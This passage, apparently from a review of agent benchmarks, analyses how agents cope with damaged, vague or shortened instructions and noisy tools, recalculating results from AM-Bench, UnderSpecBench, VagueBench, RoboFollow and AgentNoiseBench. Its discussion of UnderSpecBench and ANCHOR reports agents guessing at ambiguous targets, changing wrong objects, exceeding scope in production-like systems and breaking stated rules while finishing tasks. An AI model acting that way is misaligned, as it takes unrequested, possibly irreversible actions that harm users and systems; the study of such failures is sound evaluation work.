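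Agents break rules they have read, so separate scores are useful even when the instructions are complete. AM-Bench's full instructions contain only a few prohibitions, and agents nearly always followed them, but longer lists are harder to follow. *OctoBench* (2026) has 7,098 checklist items for 217 coding tasks, or about 33 per task, and its tests of eight models showed a consistent gap between solving a task and following the rules. In *ANCHOR* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6 percent of coding tasks but followed every engineering rule on only 19.0 percent, so on at least 24.6 percent of all tasks it completed the work but broke at least one rule. Its completion rate without the rules was 45.3 percent, only slightly higher, so a benchmark that scored only completion would have missed the problem almost entirely.

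Design work shows a similar gap. In *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), every scored run in the main set delivered files with the right structure. But across the 28 test conditions shared by Claude and OpenAI's Astra, a model acting as judge flagged at least one broken requirement in 11 conditions for Astra and five for Claude. No independent expert confirmed those flags, so the counts are less certain than those from a programmatic check.

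### Rankings under damage

Agents that do best with full instructions don't necessarily do best with damaged ones. The next table averages AM-Bench's results for each model over the four harnesses, and for each harness over the five models. The damaged columns cover all six damaged versions. "All three" is the share of cases in which the agent succeeded on all three attempts, and "asked" is the share of runs in which it requested information or permission. All figures are percentages, and the first column is calculated from the published results for the 20 model-harness pairings.

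| | Full instructions | Damaged | Damaged, all three | Damaged, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65 | 19.5 | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| **Harnesses** | | | | |
| Codex | 81 | 22.2 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| NanoBot | 80 | 16.2 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
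| NullClaw | 76 | 19.9 | 12.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenClaw | 69 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 8.5 |

With full instructions, the top three models are within two points of each other, so their order means little. The fall of the two GPT models to last place is more substantial. Excluding runs that hit the time limit, they left more of the damaged tasks unfinished than the other models, and they didn't ask more questions.

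GPT-5.6 Sol lost much less of its score than the average model in AgentPerturb, which damages instructions less severely. That robustness doesn't carry over to AM-Bench, where some versions remove the goal entirely and nobody answers the agent's questions.

Speed also affects the ranking. Each run had a 300-second limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of time in 17.5 percent of its runs with damaged instructions, compared with 0.3 percent for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Flash's five-point lead could disappear with a longer limit.

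The choice of score can reverse a ranking too. With ambiguous constraints, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a completion rate five percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower because it broke more rules. Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1 percent of damaged tasks, compared with 28.1 percent for NullClaw, but NullClaw more often succeeded in all three.

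Averages also hide how well a particular model and harness work together. NanoBot has the lowest average of the four harnesses, yet with GLM-5.3 it had the highest success rate on damaged tasks of all 20 pairings, at 30.6 percent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, its rate was only 4.9 percent. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A company choosing an agent would therefore need to test the exact combination it plans to use.

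### Estimating the value of an answer

Although AM-Bench has no simulated user, Huang and colleagues estimate how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asks a question, they replace the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions:

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is its actual success, and *F* is its average success over three runs with full instructions. For example, if an agent asked and failed, but succeeded in two of the three runs with full instructions, its score changes from zero to two thirds. The average of these scores over all runs is the estimated success rate.

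By this estimate, success with a missing goal would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent, overtaking the 31.6 percent for an ambiguous goal. Agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs when the goal was missing but only 13.2 percent when it was ambiguous. This fits the idea, suggested by the blurred prompts in LHAW, that missing information is easier to notice than vague wording. When a constraint was missing, agents asked in 4.9 percent of runs, so even perfect answers would raise success only from zero to 3.2 percent.

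The method avoids a common problem with simulated users, which is that the way they answer can favor some agents over others. But it assumes that the user answers completely and that the agent then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also ignores mistakes the agent made before asking. For example, an agent that opened a credentials file and then asked for guidance could be scored on a run in which it never opened the file.

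These assumptions probably make the estimated value of each question too high. But the estimate covers only the questions agents asked without a message telling them that a knowledgeable person was available. Agents asked more often in HiL-Bench when they received such a message, so they might also ask more here if they expected a reply.

### Guessing which object to change

UnderSpecBench concerns the maintenance of software systems, where a mistaken command can delete data or interrupt a service. Ji and colleagues based each of its 69 tasks on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behavior of a tool. The 32 prompts for each task vary in three ways:

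- Clarity of intent has four levels, from an explicit action to a request that barely indicates what to do.
- Certainty of target also has four levels, from the full name of a single object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- Breadth of consequences has two levels. The prompt places the work either in a contained setting or in a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people.

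The combinations give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts. One task is to delete a stale branch. Its clearest prompt might be "Delete the merged branch fix-login from the development repository, and leave the other branches alone." The vaguest might be "We're about to release from the shared repository. Deal with the old one." The files and the correct action are the same in both.

A program scores each run by comparing the state of the system before and after it. The designers list the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone, so the program can check whether the agent carried out the intended action, whether it acted on a wrong target, and whether it went beyond the necessary scope. An agent that deletes the right branch with a command that also deletes neighboring branches has carried out the intended action but exceeded the scope. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent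 carries out the intended action without either kind of violation.

The agents worked without anyone to approve their commands. The table gives results for the five combinations that Ji and colleagues tested. The first four columns of results are percentages of all runs, and the last is a percentage of only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Violation | Asked | Violation when acting |
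|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 58 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 56 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 56 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 68 |

The paper's best-known result is that agents violated a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Its abstract applies this range to all runs, while its introduction limits it to runs in which the agent acted. The results support the introduction. Every run in which an agent acted was either a safe success or a violation, so for Codex-5.1-mini in the Codex harness,

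32.6 / (15.5 + 32.6) ≈ 67.8%

Over all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. This rate measures the risk of giving an agent one of these prompts, while the higher rate measures the risk that an agent has done something wrong once it has acted. DeepSeek-V4 looks as safe as any of the others by the higher rate but worst by the rate over all runs, because it acted in 83 percent of runs and almost never asked for clarification.

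The published shares of safe successes, violations and unfinished runs add up to between 115 and 121 percent, even though unfinished runs are defined as those with neither the intended action nor a violation. The totals would make sense if the unfinished share included every run without the intended action, even those that changed a wrong object. In that case, DeepSeek-V4 carried out the intended action in about 62 percent of runs but did so safely in only 37 percent, a difference that a completion score alone would not show.

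### Unclear targets, intentions and consequences

An unclear target did by far the most damage. The next table compares the clearest level with the vaguest for each kind of variation, averaged over the others. The figures are percentages pooled over the five combinations, and DeepSeek-V4 counts for more because it had more scored runs. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

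| What varies | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Intent | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Consequences | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

At the vaguest level, several objects fit the description, so even a skilled agent cannot reliably tell which one the user means. An agent that acts anyway is guessing, so a success rate of 8.6 percent is unsurprising. It is more troubling that agents still acted in nearly 60 percent of those runs. Multiplying the share of runs with an action by the share of those actions that were violations gives the violation rate across all runs, which rose from about 23 percent with the clearest target to 54 percent with the vaguest.

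It's fairer to blame an agent for these guesses than for the broken rules behind AM-Bench's zero. An agent that finds three old branches can tell that the request doesn't specify which one, but an agent that reads about a useful validation packet has no clue that it should stay away from it.

Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to missing information but not to how much damage a command could do. The second conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is harder to interpret because only the wording of the prompt changes. The system stays the same, so an agent that inspects it finds no additional sign of danger. The vaguer levels of intent also mention production, so some prompts meant to describe contained damage carry a similar warning. A stronger test would let the agent see the difference in the system, such as live traffic on a server it is about to restart.

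The type of system mattered more. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14 to 38 percent of runs in the seven areas where a task changes a single object, such as a file or a project ticket. The rate was 60 percent for deployment and traffic control and 77 percent for infrastructure, where one setting can affect many services. The infrastructure figure is rough because the paper lists seven tasks in that area but counts only three in its discussion of limitations.

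Asking more questions didn't always prevent violations. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, and they recommend that harnesses include a prominent tool for it. Yet the model violated a boundary about equally often in both harnesses (32.6 and 32.2 percent of runs), and it had fewer safe successes in Codex (15.5 percent) than in OpenCode (25.3 percent). The extra questions seem to have replaced safe actions and unfinished dry runs rather than dangerous guesses, so a harness helps with safety only if the agent asks in the right cases.

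### Where the two benchmarks agree and clash

In both benchmarks, agents asked about a visible gap more readily than about an unstated limit. In AM-Bench, they asked for a missing goal far more often than for a missing permission. In UnderSpecBench, they asked more as the target became less certain, but wider consequences made little difference. An agent that can't tell which of three branches to delete has an obvious question to ask, whereas one that sees a reference to production has reason to be careful but no specific fact to ask for.

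Results from AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench appear to conflict on how dangerous an unclear target is. In AM-Bench's runs with unclear context, where it can be ambiguous which source or object the user means, agents followed the rules about 92 percent of the time. In UnderSpecBench's runs with the vaguest targets, agents committed a violation in 91 percent of the runs in which they acted.

Most of the gap comes from scoring. An AM-Bench agent that bases its report on a permitted but wrong file fails the task without breaking a rule, whereas UnderSpecBench counts changing the wrong object as a violation. Opening a confidential file breaks a rule in AM-Bench, but UnderSpecBench compares system states, so it would probably miss an agent that read the file and changed nothing.

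A missing goal cuts success in AM-Bench from 76.5 to 12.5 percent, while the vaguest intent in UnderSpecBench lowers safe success only from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. Part of this difference arises because UnderSpecBench's figures leave out runs in which the agent did nothing, and such runs make up most of AM-Bench's failures when the goal is missing. Over all runs, UnderSpecBench's safe success falls from about 37 to 17 percent, a loss of more than half. A plausible reason for the remaining difference is that many UnderSpecBench prompts with vague intent still name the exact target, which helps the agent infer what to do with it.

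The two teams also disagree on whether the model or the harness has more influence on how often agents ask. Ji and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses and DeepSeek-V4 hardly ever did. Huang and colleagues found more variation between harnesses, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points compared with 3.9 between models. Almost all of the variation between harnesses comes from one harness, NullClaw, where agents asked in more than a quarter of damaged runs. Without NullClaw, the standard deviation is 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 between models, which agrees with UnderSpecBench.

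## Shortening household instructions without changing their meaning

People omit some words because a listener wouldn't need them. Someone who asks a helper to heat the bread seldom adds "with the microwave." An agent that fails because of such an omission has a different problem from one that lacks necessary information, such as which of three branches to delete.

Whether a word is redundant depends on the surroundings as well as the sentence. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot. In one pair, the shorter instruction drops "ceramic" from a request to pour coffee into a ceramic mug. The kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one, so the shorter version doesn't specify which to use. If there were only one mug, "ceramic" would be redundant.

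Ivanova and colleagues sort the pairs by what the robot should do. In 42 percent of them, the answer depends on the user's preference, and the robot should always ask. In the rest, the answer depends on common sense, such as what to toast bread in, or on safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave, and the robot should ask about as often as a person would. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs. For example, a robot making a salad shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables, and a user who wants them unwashed has to say so.

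The tested methods list the plausible next actions and have the robot ask the user if more than one remains. A good method should list more actions for the ambiguous instruction in a pair than for the unambiguous one. The best method did so for 44 percent of pairs with Llama-3-8B and 20 percent with GPT-4. The robot typically either never asked the user or always did.

*REI-Bench* (2025) covers another common way of shortening a request, which is to replace the name of an object mentioned earlier in the conversation with a pronoun or description. The agent then has to find the name in the conversation rather than in the room.

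### How VagueBench shortens an instruction

*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests only omissions that should not change an instruction's meaning. It has 1,303 pairs of full and short instructions for tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. About half of the tasks are in kitchens. The full instructions come from *ALFRED*. Its paid annotators watched a video of each task and explained to a "smart robot" how to do it, so they tended to spell out details.

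A language-model agent first estimates how much of an instruction is redundant, and people check the estimate. The designers then shorten the instruction in one or more of nine ways:

| Type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Attribute elision | Descriptive details of an object disappear |
| Referential indirection | A less direct reference replaces the object's name |
| Quantity fuzziness | An exact number disappears |
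| Action replacement | An equivalent action replaces the original one |
| Action generalization | "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread" |
| Source omission | "take the cup from the fridge" loses "from the fridge" |
| Spatial relaxation | "on the counter next to the microwave" becomes "next to the microwave" |
| Commonsense ignorance | "pick up the knife, cut the bread" becomes "cut the bread" |
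| Visual memory removal | "put the cup back into the fridge" becomes "put the cup back" |

Finally, three annotators review each pair independently. The pair stays in the benchmark only if all three agree that both versions describe the same task and that the short version is clear in that room. The short instructions are therefore supposed to be brief but not vague, despite the benchmark's name.

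### Percentage points and percentages

Qu and colleagues tested four models that can interpret images, along with two agent workflows, ReAct and ProgPrompt. ProgPrompt writes its plan as a program. The table gives success rates in percent. The absolute drop is the difference between the two rates in percentage points, and the relative drop is that difference as a percentage of the rate with full instructions.

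| Agent | Full | Short | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5 | 28.4 | 15.1 | 34.7 |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8 | 35.2 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5 | 31.6 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4 | 29.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| ReAct | 31.0 | 25.9 | 5.1 | 16.3 |
| Average | 39.7 | 31.8 | 8.0 | 19.7 |

GPT-4o's success rate falls 9.60 points from 49.12%, a relative drop of about 19.5%. In 100 tasks, it would fail about ten of the 49 it could otherwise have done. The absolute drop is more useful for estimating how many more tasks will fail, while the relative drop is better for comparing agents that started at different levels, because an agent that succeeds only 31% of the time can't lose 40 points.

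The average loss was about eight percentage points. The paper's abstract gives it as a relative drop of 19.65 percent, which a reader could easily mistake for a loss of 20 points. A loss of eight points is still much larger than chance would explain. If the pairs are independent, even ReAct's drop is nearly three standard errors.

Relative changes can mislead when the starting value is small. The abstract also reports a 54.10 percent increase in empty plans, where the agent produces no usable plan, but the average absolute increase was 5.5 percentage points. ProgPrompt had the largest relative increase, 113 percent, as its rate rose from 4.5 to 9.7 percent. ReAct produced no empty plans with either version, so its relative change is undefined (0 / 0). The published average can be reproduced only by counting that change as zero.

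Much of the drop in GPT-4o's success rate may come from empty plans rather than bad ones. Its rate of empty plans rose from 10.3 to 18.9 percent, nearly as many points as its success rate fell, while its share of invalid actions hardly changed.

### Old models and large models

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o scored 65.1 percent on the ALFRED tasks in *EmbodiedBench* (2025), which supplied VagueBench's testing framework, and ranked close to the top. By November 2026, researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 on robot tasks in *Embodied First Exam* (2026). In one run reported in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Opus 5.5 completed a household task in ALFWorld, turning on a lamp while holding an object. In another run, in a different simulator, it failed to find a couch and sit on it. Short instructions may hurt newer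 models much less, but VagueBench's published results don't show whether they do.

Qu and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve the problem. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the relative drop in success rate was 4.2 percent for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.9 percent for the one with 32 billion and 34.7 percent for the one with 72 billion. The smallest model adds little evidence because it succeeded only 1.9 percent of the time with full instructions and 1.8 percent with short ones, so its success rate had little room to fall.

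The difference between the two larger models is too big to be chance, but something specific to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the larger of the two, is a better explanation than size. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-72B, is the same size and lost only 5.5 points, and the slightly bigger InternVL-3-78B lost 6.9.

### Which omissions did the most harm

The paper also breaks down the results by type of shortening. It doesn't name the agent behind this breakdown, but the figures fit only Qwen2.5-VL-72B, because every type lowered success by at least 14 points and no other agent lost as many as ten points overall.

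The paper doesn't list the number of pairs of each type either, but most of these counts can be inferred from the percentages. For visual memory removal, the success rates and the rates of empty plans are all multiples of 5 percent, which fits 20 pairs. The table gives the inferred counts with the success rates and drops.

| Type | Pairs | Full (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
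| Source omission | 514 | 61.9 | 14.2 | 23 |
| Attribute elision | 508 | 35.6 | 16.3 | 46 |
| Action replacement | 452 | 40.9 | 15.0 | 37 |
| Commonsense ignorance | 92 | 39.1 | 15.2 | 39 |
| Referential indirection | 69 | 33.3 | 20.3 | 61 |
| Action generalization | 68 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 60 |
| Quantity fuzziness | 25 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 60 |
| Visual memory removal | 20 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 63 |
| Spatial relaxation | unclear | 39.5 | 18.6 | 47 |

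The two largest absolute drops come from the two smallest groups. Removing visual memory reduced the number of successes from eight to three, and quantity fuzziness reduced it from ten to four. Both drops are roughly two standard errors, so these omissions probably do harm, but the results are too imprecise to rank the omissions by how much harm they do.

Source omission, which leaves out where to find an object, lowered success by 14.20 points from 61.87 percent. Action generalization, which uses a broader verb, lowered it by 22.06 points from 36.76 percent. The drops differ by about eight points, or one standard error, which is weak evidence that using a broader verb reduces success more.

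The contrast is much sharper in relative terms. The agent lost 23% of its successes (73 of 318) when the instruction omitted the source, and 60% (15 of 25) when it used the broader verb. But those 15 tasks are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and the abstracted steps in MIRAGE's kitchen, which make a similar change, did little harm. Omitting the source may have done less damage than broadening the verb because the agent can find a cup by looking around, but must already know that this simulator heats bread in the microwave.

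The types also overlap. The recovered counts alone add up to 1,748, so many pairs combine several omissions, and the drop listed for one type may be partly due to another. Success fell by 11.84 percent with one type of shortening and by 40 percent with four or more. Qu and colleagues conclude that the omissions reinforce each other, since the loss accelerates. However, the groups contain different tasks, and an instruction with four things to remove is probably longer and describes a harder job. The researchers could isolate the effect of combining omissions by shortening the same instruction once, then twice, and so on.

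### Whether the meaning really stayed the same

Some of the short versions drop a real constraint. If the full instruction asks for a cup "on the counter next to the microwave," a table beside the microwave is the wrong place, but the short version allows it. Qu and colleagues write that this kind of edit enlarges the "feasible solution space," which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged meaning.

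The scoring determines whether that matters. *ALFRED* counts an agent told to put a hot potato slice on the counter as successful if any potato slice is hot and rests on any counter top. If VagueBench keeps this rule, an agent that follows the short instruction and puts the cup on the table fails.

The same rule, that any object of the right type counts, makes other omissions safer. Removing "from the fridge", for example, can't change which cup is correct. Source omission also has the most pairs, so it gives VagueBench's most reliable evidence that agents perform worse with shortened instructions when the task stays the same. But the deleted words still helped the agent, because without them it has to search for the cup.

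A phrase can be redundant for a person but informative for an agent, as in a failure that Qu and colleagues describe. The full instruction was to wash the cabbage in the sink and put it on the counter. When they removed "in the sink," the agent tried to use the faucet instead. A person would hardly distinguish using the sink from using the faucet, but a simulator may require the agent to put the cabbage in the sink first. The phrase indicated how washing works in this simulator, so the agent's mistake may reflect unfamiliarity with the simulator more than a poor grasp of the request.

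The annotators judged the pairs by reading them, but having people carry out both versions would be a stronger check. For *ALFRED*, five people carried out 100 of the full instructions, using the same simulator and actions as the models, and succeeded 91 percent of the time. If people did equally well with VagueBench's short versions, the agents' eight-point loss would clearly be due to the agents, whereas the same loss among people would mean the instructions caused it.

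### A prompt that reduces the drop

As a remedy, Qu and colleagues add an instruction called the Context Suppression Constraint to the agent's prompt. Under this constraint, the agent should focus on the target object and its final state, not assume details the user didn't give, and ignore extra details unless the task requires them. They tested the constraint on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the agent with the largest drop.

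The paper states the improvement as "×3.36" in one place and as an increase "by 2.36 times" in another. Both figures describe how much the drop shrank. Without the added instruction, the agent lost 15.11 points. With it, the agent lost 11.29 percent of 39.98, or about 4.5 points:

15.11 / 4.5 ≈ 3.36

The second figure is the first minus 1. The agent's success rate with short instructions rose from 28.4 to about 35.5 percent, a gain of seven points, or a quarter of the original rate, so neither figure means that it succeeded three times as often.

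The drop also shrank because the agent got worse with full instructions, falling from 43.51 to 39.98 percent. That accounts for 3.5 of the 10.6 points by which the gap narrowed. The trade-off resembles the one for MIRAGE's warnings about flawed guides. If a share *f* of instructions is short, the added prompt breaks even when

7.1*f* = 3.5(1 − *f*)

which gives *f* ≈ 33 percent. Many users probably write short instructions more often than that, so the prompt could be worthwhile for this model. Nobody knows whether it would help an agent that copes better to begin with.

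The advice to ignore extra details may not be what helped. *EmbodiedBench* adds irrelevant details to the instructions in one group of household tasks. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the designers derived this group from the same 50 shorter tasks as another group, which describes objects indirectly, such as calling a refrigerator "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days." GPT-4o scored 74.0 percent on the basic tasks, 74.0 percent with added details and 60.3 percent with indirect descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.0, 76.7 and 66.0 percent.

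Extra words did not visibly lower these models' performance, but indirect descriptions may have. Each group had only 50 tasks, so the drops are suggestive at best, and GPT-4o did no worse with indirect descriptions when it worked from text without images.

### New wording for the same action

An agent can also look robust to short instructions because it barely uses the instructions. A robot facing a table with one cup and one plate may guess from the scene that it should put the cup on the plate, in which case removing words would make no difference. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this by making several tasks possible in each scene.

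They measure how much the scene leaves open in bits, using a quantity they call scene entropy. With equally common tasks, it is

*H* = Σ (*K*ₛ / *K*) log₂ *K*ₛ

where *K*ₛ is the number of tasks that share starting scene *s*, and *K* is the total number of tasks. A scene with only one task contributes zero because the robot doesn't need the instruction there. A scene with 16 tasks leaves 4 bits of uncertainty. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six starting scenes, four of which have 16 tasks each, for an average of 3.78 bits. By the same measure, the widely used LIBERO benchmark has 0.88.

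The nine models in this study turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, whereas VagueBench's planners write a plan in words. Guo and colleagues trained each model on 50 demonstrations per task in a simulator, then tested it at four levels. The table shows the results for π0.5, the model with the highest average, calculated as the mean over four groups of tasks.

| Level | What changes after training | Intent (%) | Execution (%) | Completed (%) |
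|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| L1 | Objects trade places | 56 | 53 | 50 |
| L2 | The instruction combines familiar words in a new way | 39 | 36 | 27 |
| L3 | Both | 36 | 33 | 23 |

The intent score measures whether the robot chooses the right object, place or route, even if it fumbles. The execution score measures whether it physically completes that part of the task. A fifth of the score depends on the robot stopping once it has finished.

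At every level, π0.5's execution score is within about three points of its intent score. The model could usually carry out the movement once it had chosen the right target, so most of the drop comes from choosing the wrong one. Unfamiliar actions can't explain the drop, because the test requires only movements that appeared in training.

L2 comes closest to VagueBench because the wording can change while the correct action stays the same. In one example, "the block to the right of the red ball" becomes "the block to the left of the red cylinder," which refers to the same block in the same position. On this group of spatial tasks, π0.5's intent score fell from 99.1 to 58.0 percent, and its predecessor π0's fell from 98.2 to 4.1 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models use an instruction largely as a label for a memorized task.

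The L1 results for π0 support this. When the balls switched positions and the instruction stayed the same, π0's intent score on the spatial tasks was zero, as one would expect from a robot that had memorized where to reach. But the instruction still had some influence on π0.5. Its average intent score at L2 fell from 39 percent with the new wording to 14 percent with an empty instruction.

As in VagueBench, some of the equivalences are debatable. In one group of route tasks, "avoid passing over the red slab" becomes "pass over the green slab." These mean the same thing only under RoboFollow's convention that the robot must choose between two routes. In ordinary English, a robot could avoid the red slab without crossing the green one. No model completed more than 2 percent of these reworded tasks, perhaps partly because of this convention.

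Training on more phrasings helped only some of the time. In a smaller experiment with 16 tasks, Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on one, three or five wordings of each instruction. Its intent score at L3 rose from 41.5 to 53.0 percent, but its score at L2 rose from 31.6 percent with one wording to 37.8 percent with three, then fell to 32.0 percent with five.

A better language model didn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in these scenes, while the language component of the trained π0.5 answered three. But a robot controller built on Qwen3-VL-4B had an intent score of 31.1 percent at L2, down from 67.9 percent at L0. The model's ability to answer questions about the objects didn't carry over to choosing what to pick up.

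## When correct actions fail: noise in tools and execution

Agents can also fail when their instructions are correct, as when a novice error in MIRAGE's kitchen results in too much paprika in the pan. Execution noise should be considered alongside flawed instructions because agents often can't tell the two apart.

Suppose a guide tells an agent to click a certain button, and the click has no effect. The agent should look for another route if the guide is wrong, find the right button if it clicked the wrong one, and try again if the website failed by chance.

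Trying again also helps it find out what went wrong. Assume that 10 percent of guides name a button that never works, that a working button fails 5 percent of the time, and that the agent clicked the button it meant to click. After one failure, the probability that the guide is wrong is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

After a second failure, the probability that the guide is wrong is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05²), or about 98 percent. But if working buttons fail 20 percent of the time instead of 5, two failures raise it only to 74 percent. An agent with less reliable tools therefore needs more attempts before it can sensibly give up on its guide.

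### Where the noise enters

Sometimes an agent chooses the right action but the action fails. In other cases the action works but the tool's reply is false, incomplete or late, as with MIRAGE's delayed web pages. The user's messages can also be noisy, as when a customer contradicts an earlier request. An agent can catch a failed action by checking its result, but it may need a different tool to check a false reply, and only the customer can resolve a contradiction.

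It also matters whether the agent can undo the damage. The agent can safely repeat a failed search because it changes nothing. But a payment that times out may already have gone through, and trying again would then charge the customer twice.

Tests with random action failures predate language-model agents. Atari games responded identically to the same button presses every time, so a game-playing program could score well by memorizing a sequence of them. From about 2018, researchers commonly used "sticky actions," where the game had a 25 percent chance of repeating the program's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. A memorized sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game, so the program has to respond to what is on the screen.

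### How small failures add up

Suppose a task takes 30 actions, and each fails independently with a probability of 5 percent. The share of episodes with no failure at all is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

If the agent notices every failure and can retry each action once, an action stops it only by failing twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25 percent. The share of successful episodes is then

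(1 − 0.05²)³⁰ ≈ 93%

The agent gets this benefit only if it notices the failures. If it notices only half of them, each action succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, and the success rate over 30 actions is about 45 percent.

Irreversible errors remove the benefit as well. The smoky-lime taco needs four seasonings. If the cook can't take out excess seasoning, those four actions get no second chance, and the success rate falls to

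0.95⁴ × (1 − 0.05²)²⁶ ≈ 76%

If none of the 30 actions allows a retry, the chance of success is back to 21 percent. A real cook could throw the dish away and start again, but that would take more time and ingredients.

Real failures are rarely independent. During an outage, a retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt. A failure can also make later mistakes more likely, because its error message stays in the text the model reads. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B completed 40.1 percent of household tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7 percent when failed actions made up at least 40 percent of the history. Harder tasks produce more errors, which must explain part of this gap. But deleting the failed turns improved results, so leaving them in the history seems to do some harm.

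Some harnesses retry failed tool calls automatically. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent software that does this up to three times. Three retries would raise the success rate in the example above to more than 99.9 percent, but retrying a payment that might already have gone through would be dangerous.

### User noise and tool noise

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to existing benchmarks, based on problems that were common and harmful in large logs of conversations between users and agents. The user noise consists of ambiguous or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. The tool noise consists of failed calls, incomplete replies, factual errors, and misleading or irrelevant content.

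A language model inserts this noise by rewriting what the user or the tool returns to the agent. The researchers tuned the language model's prompt to lower the score of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then froze the prompt and used it for every model. The types of noise come from real use, but their severity comes from this tuning, so the results don't estimate how much noise lowers agents' scores in ordinary use.

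The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from the published scores of 25 model configurations. τ²-bench covers customer service, VitaBench covers deliveries, shops and travel, and the search questions require facts from several documents.

| Tasks | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 63.6 | 56.5 | 41.8 |
| VitaBench | 41.4 | 33.5 | 31.8 |
| Search questions | 36.4 | not tested | 29.2 |

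The paper reports an average drop of 20.8 percent, which must be relative because the five drops in the table average about 11 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They argue that a model can repair a garbled request from general knowledge, but a tool's reply may be its only evidence about the state of an order. This fits the results on τ²-bench, where tool noise lowered scores by three times as many points as user noise did. On VitaBench, the two lowered scores by nearly the same amount, so the difference depends heavily on the tasks.

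Contradictory instructions were the most harmful type of user noise, while ambiguity did relatively little damage. Failed calls were the most harmful tool problem. Noise in the middle of a task hurt more than noise near the beginning or end. The researchers suggest that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they readily build on whatever they have just read.

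The paper also argues that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, are often less robust because they invent explanations for the noise. Its main results give little support for this. Of the eight models tested in versions with and without extended reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their τ²-bench score to tool noise in the reasoning version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 71 to 48 percent without extended reasoning and from 73 to 57 percent with it.

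### Failures that look like success

In a test of newer models, false tool replies did more damage than failed calls. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and gave each task four faulty versions. The fault was either temporary or permanent, and it was either a visible error message or a believable but wrong reply, such as a negative stock count caused by a delayed inventory update.

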